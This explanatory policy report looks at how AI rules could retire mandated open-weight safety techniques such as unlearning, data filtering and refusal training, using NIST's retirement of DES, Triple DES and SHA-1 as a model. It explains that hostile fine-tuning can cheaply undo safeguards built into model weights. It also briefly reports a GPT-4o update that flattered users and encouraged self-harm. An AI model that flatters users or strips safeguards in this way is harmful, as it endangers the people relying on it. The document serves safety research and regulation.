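# Retiring mandated AI safety techniques that research shows to have failed

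## What does it mean for a rule to name a safety technique, and why might it need to be retired?

AI rules sometimes name a particular safety technique, and either require developers to use it or treat its use as a sign that a model is safe. Research may later show that the technique does not work as the rule-makers expected. Retirement is the process by which the technique then loses its approval, from the first warning to the day when nobody may rely on it for new work. Cryptography standards bodies have a routine for this, with its own vocabulary, and the question is how much of it AI rules could borrow.

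The problem is most urgent for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes real benefits of open release. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so open release lets smaller groups study and adapt systems they could not have built. It also lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. However, open release also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards.

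### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen what users type, block harmful answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It has no such control over copies that users download and run themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable filters around an open-weight model. The developer also cannot recall the model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

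The only remaining safeguards are those the developer builds into the weights before release. Attackers can target even these by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious. Three techniques for doing so come up repeatedly.

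Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged every document that contained two or more suspect terms, and a small classifier then picked out which flagged documents to remove. Fewer than 10% of documents went to the classifier, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use hazardous information pasted into the prompt, and filtering does not help with a model that has already been trained. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version, applied to gpt-oss, was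 ineffective.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. Europeans can demand that a company delete their personal data, and from about 2016 researchers looked for ways to comply without retraining the whole model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe how the aim then widened from removing the influence of particular documents to preventing whole kinds of output. In a safety setting, the developer usually trains the finished model further. Circuit breaking, one method that O'Brien and colleagues tested, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on harmless text steady.

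Refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. Developers fine-tune the model on sample answers and human ratings until it declines requests for things like help with a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described this general kind of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models whose safeguards were deliberately trained away are already in circulation.

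### Suppression and removal

Two people might both fail a French vocabulary test even though one has never studied the language and the other spoke it well at school. After two weeks in Lyon, the second is chatting again. The difference between them shows up in how long each takes to learn French, not in their test results.

Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, where someone can recover it with much less effort than teaching it afresh. Removal means that recovering the knowledge takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. To tell which a developer has achieved, evaluators run a tampering test, in which they modify the model's weights and measure what knowledge returns.

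Present evidence suggests that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Unlearning can also be undone unintentionally. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that tend to recover the forgotten content after further training on harmless data, which ideally does not happen to a model retrained without that content. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning left the model's internal representations almost unchanged through the first two-thirds of its layers, and that they diverged sharply only near the output. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) examines a simpler way to recover a missing fact, which is to infer it from related facts. For example, a model that no longer names a man's grandmother when asked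 directly may still name his mother, and then his mother's mother.

"Removal" can describe how a developer trained a model or how much effort an attacker needs to recover the removed material. Bogen and colleagues use it in the first sense, to mean training a new model on data that lack the offending documents. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving a dataset out can ensure that the weights carry no information about it, yet put no limit on how fast the model later learns the material from related knowledge. Many different sets of weights can also express the same model, and a guarantee has to hold for whichever set is easiest to attack. On that argument, even data filtering may add little resistance. This seems hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, although that experiment measured particular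 attacks on the weights as released, while the newer argument concerns the fastest attack available. Data filtering currently looks like the stronger technique, but it too could become a candidate for retirement.

Removal also doesn't guarantee safety. Casper and colleagues note that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it isn't clear that having to obtain the training text would stop many people.

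### Requirement, safe harbour, example

Rules that name a technique can differ greatly in how strictly they bind developers. The simplest form is a requirement, such as "developers of open-weight models shall apply unlearning to hazardous biological knowledge." A developer who does something else instead, even something better, breaks the rule. Drafters sometimes soften this with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method performs comparably.

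A safe harbour leaves developers free to choose a technique but rewards one choice. For example, a rule might require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent misuse, and provide that applying unlearning satisfies this requirement. A cautious lawyer will then recommend unlearning even though it isn't mandatory.

The weakest way for a rule to name a technique is as an example, as in "developers shall take appropriate measures, such as data filtering or unlearning." This doesn't legally require anyone to use the technique, but in practice examples can come to be treated as requirements. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004) observe in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a Harvard workshop with officials from a dozen government agencies, that voluntary codes of practice sometimes become the prescriptions that a flexible rule was supposed to replace. A small firm with no safety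 researchers will tend to adopt the listed techniques.

A "mandated technique" is a method that a rule requires by name, or accepts by name as proof of compliance. A method that a rule mentions only as an example is not a mandated technique, though it may gradually become one. Rule-makers can easily find techniques to name in any of these three ways. The four earlier overviews of open-weight safeguards that Casper and colleagues compare all include both data curation and unlearning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, specifically recommends unlearning to open-weight developers, but the same passage calls such approaches "early-stage and technically demanding". Lawmakers can easily lose such a caveat when they turn a recommendation into a statute.

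Instead of naming a technique, a rule can set a performance test, which requires a measured result and lets the developer choose the method. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires plants to stay at least three feet from a railway track but lets the railway decide whether to mow, spray or pave. For an open-weight model, the rule might specify an amount of fine-tuning and the highest score the model may then get on a test of hazardous knowledge.

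Developers have begun to run tests of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the company's gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other systems. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which fell below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a similar fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models.

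The line between rules that name a technique and rules that set a performance test is blurry, because a test that only one known technique can pass effectively names that technique. A US court, quoted in a Mercatus Center paper, remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the vehicle to have lights.

### Why regulators name techniques anyway

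If the result is what matters, it may seem odd to write anything but performance tests. Regulators have decent reasons.

One reason for a rule to name a technique is that compliance is easy to check. Decker (2018) explains in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* that a precise rule gives the enforcer a yes-or-no question, with no need to investigate each firm's circumstances. An inspector can see from a developer's records whether it ran an unlearning procedure, but finding out whether the procedure worked takes computing power, specialists and access to the model.

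Firms also benefit, because a developer who knows in advance what counts as compliance can plan and invest around it. This matters most to small firms, for which finding an adequate method may cost more than the method itself. Coglianese and colleagues report that some small firms would prefer to be told exactly what to do.

Performance tests also have problems. They work well where an inspector can measure the outcome directly, as with smoke from a chimney, but for rare catastrophes the regulator has to rely on predictions. One warning at the workshop was about "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that model their own safety. Firms can also cheat. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes how Volkswagen evaded a US performance standard on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Tampering tests are also immature. A safeguard that holds against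 some attacks may fail against others, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

There is too little evidence to settle which kind of rule works better. Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none, and Decker, writing later, still found little. Their workshop did suggest that prescribing a design may be the better choice when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Open-weight models may pose a high enough risk, but unlearning is not known to work well.

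### Compliance without safety

Suppose a rule accepts unlearning as proof that a developer has dealt with a model's hazardous knowledge. The developer applies a published method, checks that the model now fails questions about it, files the paperwork and releases the weights. A week later, someone restores the knowledge by fine-tuning the model for an afternoon. The model is now about as dangerous as if the rule had never existed, but the regulator has no ground for complaint because the developer complied in full.

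In one respect the outcome is worse than having no rule, because a developer protected by a safe harbour has less reason to pay for a more robust method, such as filtering the data and training from scratch. Coglianese and colleagues report the complaint that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", since the level of safety it delivers may be unknown and sometimes has never been examined. Decker describes a related mindset in which firms meet the listed requirements and leave the actual goal to the regulator.

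Precise rules become outdated in fast-moving fields and take a long time to replace. Decker quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's figures for the US Environmental Protection Agency: over a year and a half to prepare a rule, half a year for public comments, and sixteen months to analyse them and issue the result. That is more than three years, while in AI safety research a single paper can discredit a method. Nobody can recall released model weights, so a late correction protects only against future models. Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. A rule that includes a way to retire techniques is an attempt to act early without entrenching ones that fail.

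### The vocabulary of retirement

Most of the terms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards for federal systems. Its guidance, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019), gives algorithms a status. A deprecated technique is still allowed, but experts know it is weak and it is being phased out. A disallowed technique is no longer permitted for new use. Legacy use is permission to keep using a disallowed technique to process data that was protected before the technique was disallowed.

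One algorithm can have two of these statuses at once. In an October 2024 draft, NIST proposed retiring ECB, a simple way of applying the standard cipher AES, as a way to keep data confidential. According to SafeLogic's *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*, a vendor's summary, ECB would be "disallowed" for encryption and "legacy use" for decryption, so an office could no longer encrypt new files with it but could still open old ones.

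Two further terms come from ordinary legislation. A review clause obliges someone to re-examine a rule by a date or after an event. A British policy of 2011, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd March 2011* (2011), required ministers to publish a review of a new regulation within five years, asking whether it was meeting its aims, whether it was still needed and whether they could improve it. A sunset clause makes a rule or an approval lapse on a date unless someone renews it. Most of Australia's secondary legislation expires this way after about ten years unless the government acts, according to the country's Office of Best Practice Regulation (2022). The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2022) observes that legislators like sunset clauses for controversial laws passed in a hurry, because they can tell critics that the law is not permanent. If nobody acts by the deadline,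 a rule with only a review clause stays in force, while a rule with a sunset clause lapses.

Cryptography is the usual model for retirement because it has long faced the same problem. Its standards name algorithms, outside researchers attack those algorithms in public, and buyers can't judge a product by looking at it, since a broken cipher's output looks as scrambled as a sound one's. NIST therefore plans for failure, telling users to prepare for changes "because of algorithm breaks" or more powerful computing. Roginsky and Vassilev (2015), both NIST staff members, write that the agency first announced transition plans in 2005. The reasons they give include the cipher DES, which had a short key that attackers had broken long before, and attacks on SHA-1, a function that computes short fingerprints of files.

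## How did NIST retire DES, Triple DES and SHA-1?

NIST issues its cryptographic rules in two main forms. A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) needs the approval of the Secretary of Commerce. A Special Publication (SP), such as Barker and Roginsky's transition guidance, SP 800-131A, is a recommendation that NIST can publish and revise by itself. NIST writes both for federal agencies, but private firms often follow them too. NIST can withdraw an algorithm's specification on one date and forbid agencies to use the algorithm on another.

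### DES: a key that became too short

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher, a procedure that scrambles text with a secret key so that only someone with the same key can read it. The US government adopted it in 1977 for federal agencies to protect sensitive but unclassified information (NIST, 2005). DES scrambles text in blocks of 64 bits, or about eight characters. Its key is 56 bits long, which allows 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) different keys.

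NIST retired DES because its key was too short. An attacker can try every key until one turns the scrambled text into something readable, and the only defence is to have too many keys to try. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could search all the DES keys in a day. Few organisations could afford one then, but computing got cheaper while the key stayed the same length.

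The DES standard required officials to review it every five years, and they reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In the 1993 version, NIST warned that it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, due in 1998.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that even a small organisation could carry out the search. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The year before, volunteers who pooled thousands of ordinary computers had taken months to find one.

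By then NIST was already looking for a successor. In 1997 it had invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Fifteen designs went through several years of public attack and analysis, and in October 2000 NIST chose the one by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became FIPS 197 in November 2001. The shortest AES key is 128 bits, and a machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every AES key of that length.

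AES was therefore unfinished when NIST completed its review of DES in 1999. NIST reaffirmed DES once more but effectively deprecated it. According to the Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005), NIST warned that it could no longer support DES on its own for many applications and told agencies with older DES systems to start moving to Triple DES, which runs the same cipher three times.

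In July 2004, almost three years after AES became a standard, NIST proposed withdrawing DES. Fifteen organisations and individuals commented, two of them federal bodies. Seven supported the withdrawal. Five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised problems with the transition or asked NIST to keep the specifications available. The other three objected, citing the large sums they and others had invested in DES technology.

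Some commenters argued that DES should stay because the market used it widely. NIST replied that it no longer protected federal information adequately. Other commenters pointed out that the entertainment industry used DES to secure live broadcasts and digital television signals. NIST left the specifications online for private users but marked them as inadequate for federal information. The withdrawal ended the government's endorsement of DES but did not forbid anyone outside government to use it.

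One commenter asked NIST to allow products that could only decrypt, so that agencies could still open their old files. NIST pointed instead to draft guidance that recommended re-encrypting those files with an approved algorithm strong enough to protect the information for the rest of its life. The later "legacy use" status is less demanding because it lets owners leave old files as they are.

The withdrawal of DES took effect on 19 May 2005. Agencies could not replace every DES device that day, so NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) gave them until 19 May 2007 to move to AES or Triple DES. Until then, they could keep using DES in equipment that had already passed NIST's tests. NIST labelled the DES entry for that equipment "transitional phase only" in its public list and included the end date.

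NIST had also stopped certifying new DES implementations on 9 February 2005, three months before the withdrawal, except those already under contract for testing. As a result, few new approved products could enter the market while agencies were trying to get rid of the old ones.

During the two years, DES kept its formal approval in tested equipment, but NIST strongly recommended against any continued use and told agencies that they had to accept the risk. NIST considered DES inadequate for data that had to stay confidential for more than a very short time. After the deadline, agencies could no longer use equipment whose only approved cipher was DES. The plan still let agencies run DES as a component of Triple DES, and it did not affect one use of DES within the government's digital signature standard.

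### Triple DES: a stopgap with small blocks

Triple DES gave users longer keys without making them adopt an entirely new cipher. NIST (2023) describes it as an interim replacement for DES. In 2005 NIST expected that agencies could use it "for the foreseeable future", but encouraged them to choose AES.

NIST published Triple DES in May 2004 as a Special Publication, SP 800-67. When one commenter on the DES withdrawal asked for a full FIPS instead, NIST declined because it wanted to steer people towards AES, which was faster and slightly more secure. In 1999 NIST had recommended Triple DES as the replacement for DES, but Triple DES became the second choice once AES became a standard in November 2001.

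Triple DES came in two variants. The stronger, three-key Triple DES, uses three different keys, while the weaker, two-key Triple DES, uses the same key for the first and third runs of DES. In *Transitions*, the first version of their guidance, Barker and Roginsky (2011) put the strength of the three-key variant at 112 bits and the two-key variant at 80, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

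The strength of two-key Triple DES depends on how much data the attacker has. Researchers published an attack in 1991 that uses pairs, each made up of a readable block and its encrypted version, all produced with the same key. With 2^n such pairs, the strength is 120 − n bits, so it is 80 bits against an attacker with 2^40 pairs (about a trillion) and 100 bits against one with 2^20 pairs (about a million).

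NIST used this formula to write a partial approval. From January 2011, agencies could encrypt no more than 2^20 blocks, about eight megabytes, with a single set of two-key Triple DES keys. An agency that could not replace its equipment at once could limit the damage by changing keys often. NIST called this status "restricted", meaning deprecated with extra conditions, and ended it after 2015.

Three-key Triple DES had another weakness, which extra keys could not fix. Like DES, it encrypted text in 64-bit blocks. In a common way of using such a cipher, the system mixes each encrypted block into the next block of text before encrypting that text. If two encrypted blocks are identical, an eavesdropper can compare the encrypted blocks just before them and work out how the two original blocks of text differ. An eavesdropper who already knows one of those blocks of text can then read the other.

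There are 2^64 possible blocks, but a repeat is likely after far fewer, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The chance of at least one repeat is about one in 34 million after 2^20 blocks and roughly 39% after 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes. In 1977 hardly anyone would have sent that much under one key, but a fast modern connection can carry it in a few minutes.

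In 2012 NIST limited three-key Triple DES to 2^32 blocks per set of keys, which was already in the range where repeated encrypted blocks become likely. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated an attack they named Sweet32. They captured about 785 gigabytes of traffic from a long-running web connection and recovered a secret login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in to a website. In a 2017 revision, NIST disallowed two-key Triple DES and cut the three-key limit to 2^20 blocks, a reduction of more than 4,000-fold. Under the new limit, a user sending a large video would have had to change keys hundreds of times.

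Barker and Roginsky's 2019 guidance then deprecated Triple DES for encryption and other ways of applying new protection through 2023, and disallowed it for these purposes after 31 December of that year, which gave agencies nearly five years' notice. In June 2023 NIST announced that it would withdraw SP 800-67, the Triple DES specification, on 1 January 2024, the day after the deadline for new use. With DES, the ban had come two years after NIST withdrew the specification.

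Agencies may still decrypt old data with Triple DES, but this does not make the data safe. Barker and Roginsky explain in their October 2024 draft that weak encryption exposes a file even if its owner never opens it, because an attacker may already have a copy. They advise telling users that the information is no longer confidential, and cancelling or replacing any secrets it contained. Their 2011 guidance adds that a file in secure storage may still be private if nobody has copied it, and that its owner can re-encrypt it with a stronger algorithm.

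Old digital signatures need different treatment. The main danger is that someone will trust a forged one, so an application can reject signatures made with a weak algorithm or display a warning. The owner of an exposed file has no similar way to protect it afterwards.

### SHA-1: an early warning and a long retirement

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Even a small change to a file produces a very different fingerprint, so people can compare fingerprints to check whether a file has changed. SHA-1 does not keep the file secret. NIST first specified it in 1995.

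Digital signature software usually signs a document's fingerprint, not the whole document, so a signature is trustworthy only if nobody can make two documents with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. A fraudster who could produce one might get a company to sign a harmless contract, then attach the signature to a second contract with very different terms.

NIST planned to retire SHA-1 before the attack that discredited it. In August 2004 researchers announced collisions in several related hash functions, including the widely used MD5, and broke a weakened version of SHA-1. NIST (2004) judged that these results did not cast doubt on the security of the full function, but it still planned to phase SHA-1 out by 2010 because of advances in technology. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002) had already specified three stronger replacements, which became part of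 the SHA-2 family.

In February 2005, FCW's *Hashing out encryption* quoted William Burr of NIST as saying "SHA-1 is not broken" and that there was little reason to expect it to be broken soon. That year the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack on the full SHA-1 function.

Finding a collision in a sound 160-bit hash function should take about 2^80 operations. For SHA-1, Wang's method, with later improvements, needed about 2^63, roughly 130,000 times fewer. NIST (2006) accepted that the attack was practical for an adversary with large resources, eleven years before anyone produced an actual SHA-1 collision.

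In March 2006, NIST responded to the attack by telling agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and similar purposes as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010. The attack made this advice more urgent but did not bring forward the deadline, which NIST had planned beforehand.

NIST also limited the advice to uses in which a collision would matter. Many systems use a hash function with a secret key to check that a message is genuine, and Wang's attack did not seem to affect these checks. Agencies could keep using SHA-1 for them, for deriving keys and for generating random numbers. This spared agencies a good deal of work, but SHA-1 remained an approved algorithm for years after NIST accepted that one of its central properties had failed.

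#### The missed deadline

Barker and Roginsky's guidance came out in January 2011, just after the deadline for agencies to stop making signatures with SHA-1, and gave them three more years. It deprecated making new SHA-1 signatures from 2011 through 2013, disallowed it afterwards, and classed checking old ones as a legacy use.

In the guidance, NIST also explains why it extended the deadline for keys used in signatures. In 2005 it had expected attackers to break the common 1,024-bit keys, or come close, by the end of 2010, but progress was slower. Researchers did not break a 768-bit key until December 2009, after six months of computing, and they estimated that a 1,024-bit key would be a thousand times harder to break. Some widely used systems also still required 1,024-bit keys. NIST decided that agencies could accept the risk until the end of 2013.

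This reasoning fits SHA-1 less well. Attacks on keys had improved more slowly than NIST expected, but its own staff had seen little reason to expect the attack on SHA-1 before it appeared. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the reported attacks, then treated SHA-1 as having 80 bits of strength for signatures "for the purpose of discussion", even though NIST had accepted an estimate of 63 bits five years earlier. NIST seems to have extended the deadline more because of the state of agencies' equipment than because of new evidence about SHA-1. No public collision appeared before the new deadline, so the extension may have done little harm, but NIST could not have known that in 2011.

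NIST repeated its advice on signatures in 2012 and 2015. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and SecurityWeek reports that the organisations that issue them stopped issuing them with SHA-1 on 1 January 2017. The following month, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI Amsterdam disclosed the first practical collision attack, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022). They published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

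In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent, a Sweet32 researcher, and Thomas Peyrin went further in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, showing how to make two files collide even when they begin with different content chosen by the attacker. This makes fraud easier, because an attacker can start with two documents that name different people and add material to make their fingerprints match.

#### The last approved uses

By 2022 SHA-1 had been unacceptable for new signatures for more than eight years, but agencies could still use it for other purposes. That June NIST (2022) opened a review of FIPS 180-4, the standard that specifies SHA-1, and asked the public what to consider in setting a timetable for disallowing SHA-1. On 15 December it announced that agencies would have to stop using SHA-1 to apply any new protection by 31 December 2030. NIST cited Leurent and Peyrin's paper as evidence that attacks on the remaining uses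 were becoming more severe.

NIST gave long notice because suppliers had to change their products. It told them that they had eight years to submit versions without SHA-1, and that after 2030 the federal government would not buy products that still used it. It also advised them to submit early, since a backlog often builds up before a deadline. Agencies, however, were to move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible.

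NIST has not yet removed SHA-1 from its hash standard. In March 2023, NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* confirmed that a new version, FIPS 180-5, would leave SHA-1 out, but work on it had not begun. In April 2026, NIST still listed FIPS 180-5 as a planned publication, and it does not appear to have released a draft.

The third revision of SP 800-131A also seems to be unfinished. Barker and Roginsky published a draft in October 2024 and took comments until that December, but their 2019 guidance still appears to be in force. The draft would deprecate SHA-1 for its remaining uses through 2030 and permit only legacy use afterwards.

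Retiring an algorithm can also require NIST to find and amend every other rule that relies on it. On 19 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would revise its guidance on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. It expects to deprecate or disallow the algorithm combinations that use SHA-1 in TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol.

To find outdated documents, NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* now aims to review each cryptographic publication every five years. A board can propose to reaffirm, update, revise, convert or withdraw it. FIPS 180-4 dates from August 2015, so its review began almost two years late by that measure. The board then took only nine months to reach a final decision, including two rounds of public comment, but carrying out the decision has been slower.

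### How long the retirements took

The table shows the time from the first credible attack to each later step, rounded to the nearest year. For DES, the 1998 machine counts as the first credible attack and the 1999 warning counts as deprecation. SHA-1 has two rows because NIST retired it for signatures long before its other uses.

| Algorithm and use | First credible attack | Deprecated | Disallowed for new use | Specification withdrawn |
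|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1998 | 1999 (1 year) | May 2007 (9 years) | May 2005 (7 years) |
| Three-key Triple DES | 2016 | 2019 (3 years) | End of 2023 (7 years) | January 2024 (7 years) |
| SHA-1 for signatures | 2005 | 2011 (6 years) | End of 2013 (9 years) | Planned by end of 2030 (26 years) |
| SHA-1 for other uses | 2020 | Proposed in 2024 draft (5 years) | Planned after 2030 (11 years) | Planned by end of 2030 (11 years) |

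In every row, new use ended or will end seven to eleven years after the attack. This may be partly a coincidence, since there are so few cases, and the figures depend on what counts as a credible attack. Counting from Diffie and Hellman's argument in 1977, DES took 30 years to retire. The mathematics behind the Triple DES attack was also familiar long before 2016. But if the attack on SHA-1 is taken to be the public collision of 2017, the first practical break, then NIST disallowed SHA-1 signatures more than three years before the attack.

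The time between deprecation and disallowance varied too, from three years for SHA-1 signatures to almost eight for DES. DES was the easiest of the three to break, yet agencies could keep using it for the longest time after deprecation, partly because its permanent successor did not exist yet. An AI rule that borrowed these timetables would let a discredited technique count as compliance for several years unless its drafters shortened them.

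### Was a replacement ready?

In 1999, AES was still two years away, so NIST directed agencies from DES to Triple DES. Because Triple DES reused the DES cipher, it could serve as an interim replacement, but agencies that adopted it later had to switch again. NIST retired Triple DES almost nineteen years after it withdrew DES.

AES was the obvious replacement for Triple DES. It had been a federal standard for more than seventeen years when NIST deprecated Triple DES in 2019, and NIST had recommended it over Triple DES for most of that time. The remaining task was to persuade people to replace equipment that still worked.

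The retirement of SHA-1 shows that an approved replacement may still be hard to use. NIST specified SHA-2 in 2002, three years before Wang's attack and more than eight years before it deprecated SHA-1 signatures, but in 2006 most deployed systems still did not support SHA-2. Recipients need software that can check a signature, so an agency could not switch until the people it dealt with had switched too. NIST expected this problem to last several years.

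NIST also worried that SHA-2, the replacement for SHA-1, might fail. The two belong to the same general family of designs, so similar techniques might work against SHA-2, although NIST thought a practical attack unlikely within a decade. It therefore planned a public competition, like the one for AES, to find another hash function before anyone needed it. The competition produced SHA-3, which NIST published in August 2015. NIST approved SHA-3 for use alongside SHA-2 and told agencies that they did not currently need to switch from SHA-2 to SHA-3.

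## What makes a cryptographic deadline bind, and when has the system failed?

NIST's transition guidance lists algorithms and dates, but equipment that uses a disallowed algorithm keeps working after the deadline. The dates matter because laboratories test products against the list and federal agencies are supposed to buy only products that have passed. Retirement also goes better when suppliers get early warning and can swap one algorithm for another. Weak algorithms have often survived because one of these conditions was missing.

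### A status for each use

Barker and Roginsky give each use of an algorithm its own status, as in these entries from their 2019 guidance:

| Algorithm | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | Making new signatures | Disallowed, unless NIST guidance for a particular protocol permits it |
| SHA-1 | Checking existing signatures | Legacy use |
| SHA-1 | Non-signature uses where collisions don't matter | Acceptable |
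| Three-key Triple DES | Encrypting | Deprecated through 2023, then disallowed |
| Three-key Triple DES | Decrypting | Legacy use |
| AES | Encrypting and decrypting | Acceptable |

NIST can also treat old and new systems differently. From 2019, agencies could keep encrypting with Triple DES in existing applications but could not build it into new ones. An AI rule could make similar distinctions, for example by accepting unlearning as a way to honour a request to delete personal data, but not as protection against someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge.

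In 2019, "acceptable" meant that an algorithm was safe to use and had no known security risk. In their October 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky define it more modestly, as approved for use in line with NIST's guidance. The draft is also stricter about legacy use. By default, software should treat old data it processes under legacy use as no more trustworthy than unprotected data.

### From a status to a purchase

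Agencies mostly buy cryptography inside other products, such as laptops and routers. The part that encrypts and signs data is called a cryptographic module, and it may be a chip or a software library. An independent laboratory tests the module against the FIPS 140 standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results and issue a certificate.

Federal agencies have to use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, and since 2002 the law has not let them waive the requirement. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection. The whole module has to pass, so a vendor can't satisfy the rule just by using AES, or even by showing that its version of AES computes the right answers. NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate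 number and to check it against the public list.

Certificates also expire after five years, under a limit NIST introduced in February 2017. For example, a module for the programming language Go received its certificate on 13 November 2026, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) gives its end date as 12 November 2031. An expired certificate moves to a "historical" list. Agencies should not put a module on this list into a new system, but they can buy it for an old one, and can keep using it if they judge the risk acceptable. Revocation is harsher, because nobody may cite a revoked certificate as proof of compliance.

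NIST can also move a certificate to the historical list early if an algorithm in the module loses its approval. For each retired algorithm, NIST publishes the last day laboratories can submit modules that use it and, in some cases, the day existing certificates become historical. NIST uses these dates to apply a change in an algorithm's status to products on the market, but it has done so unevenly.

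Older methods for key wrapping (encrypting one key with another) and key establishment (how two parties arrive at a shared key) were due to lose approval at the end of 2017. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, the agency enforced the key-wrapping deadline and moved the affected certificates to the historical list, but it postponed the key-establishment deadline because common applications relied on methods that its standards did not yet include.

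NIST published one of the revised standards in April 2018 and disallowed most of the older key-establishment methods after 2020. It moved many of the affected modules to the historical list on 1 July 2022, according to *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The move came four and a half years after the original deadline. NIST had relaxed its deadlines only where its standards did not cover what people needed.

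When the ban on new Triple DES encryption took effect, NIST moved modules that offered it to the historical list only if they were certified under FIPS 140-3, the newest version of the standard. It did not move those certified under the older FIPS 140-2. A product could therefore keep an active certificate while offering a cipher that agencies could no longer use to encrypt new data, and agencies were responsible for knowing this.

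### When FIPS 140-2 certificates expired

FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says the new standard made few major technical changes, though it relied on international standards and needed new procedures. NIST stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022, and the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

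The certificates lapsed on a date that NIST had set years before, without any attack prompting it, so the lapse is a good example of a sunset clause. Existing systems kept running, but anyone building a new federal system now needed a FIPS 140-3 module, and the queue for certificates was long. In July 2026 FedRAMP counted 614 certified vendors, with 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. NIST lists 77 certificates issued between 22 September and 26 November. At that pace, clearing a queue as long as July's would take about fourteen months.

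Cloud providers whose new modules were still awaiting certification had three options. They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the historical one, or install the new one before its certificate arrived. FedRAMP told them to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability, and declined to help them choose. A provider that upgraded early therefore had to list the upgrade as a vulnerability, even if NIST later certified the same code.

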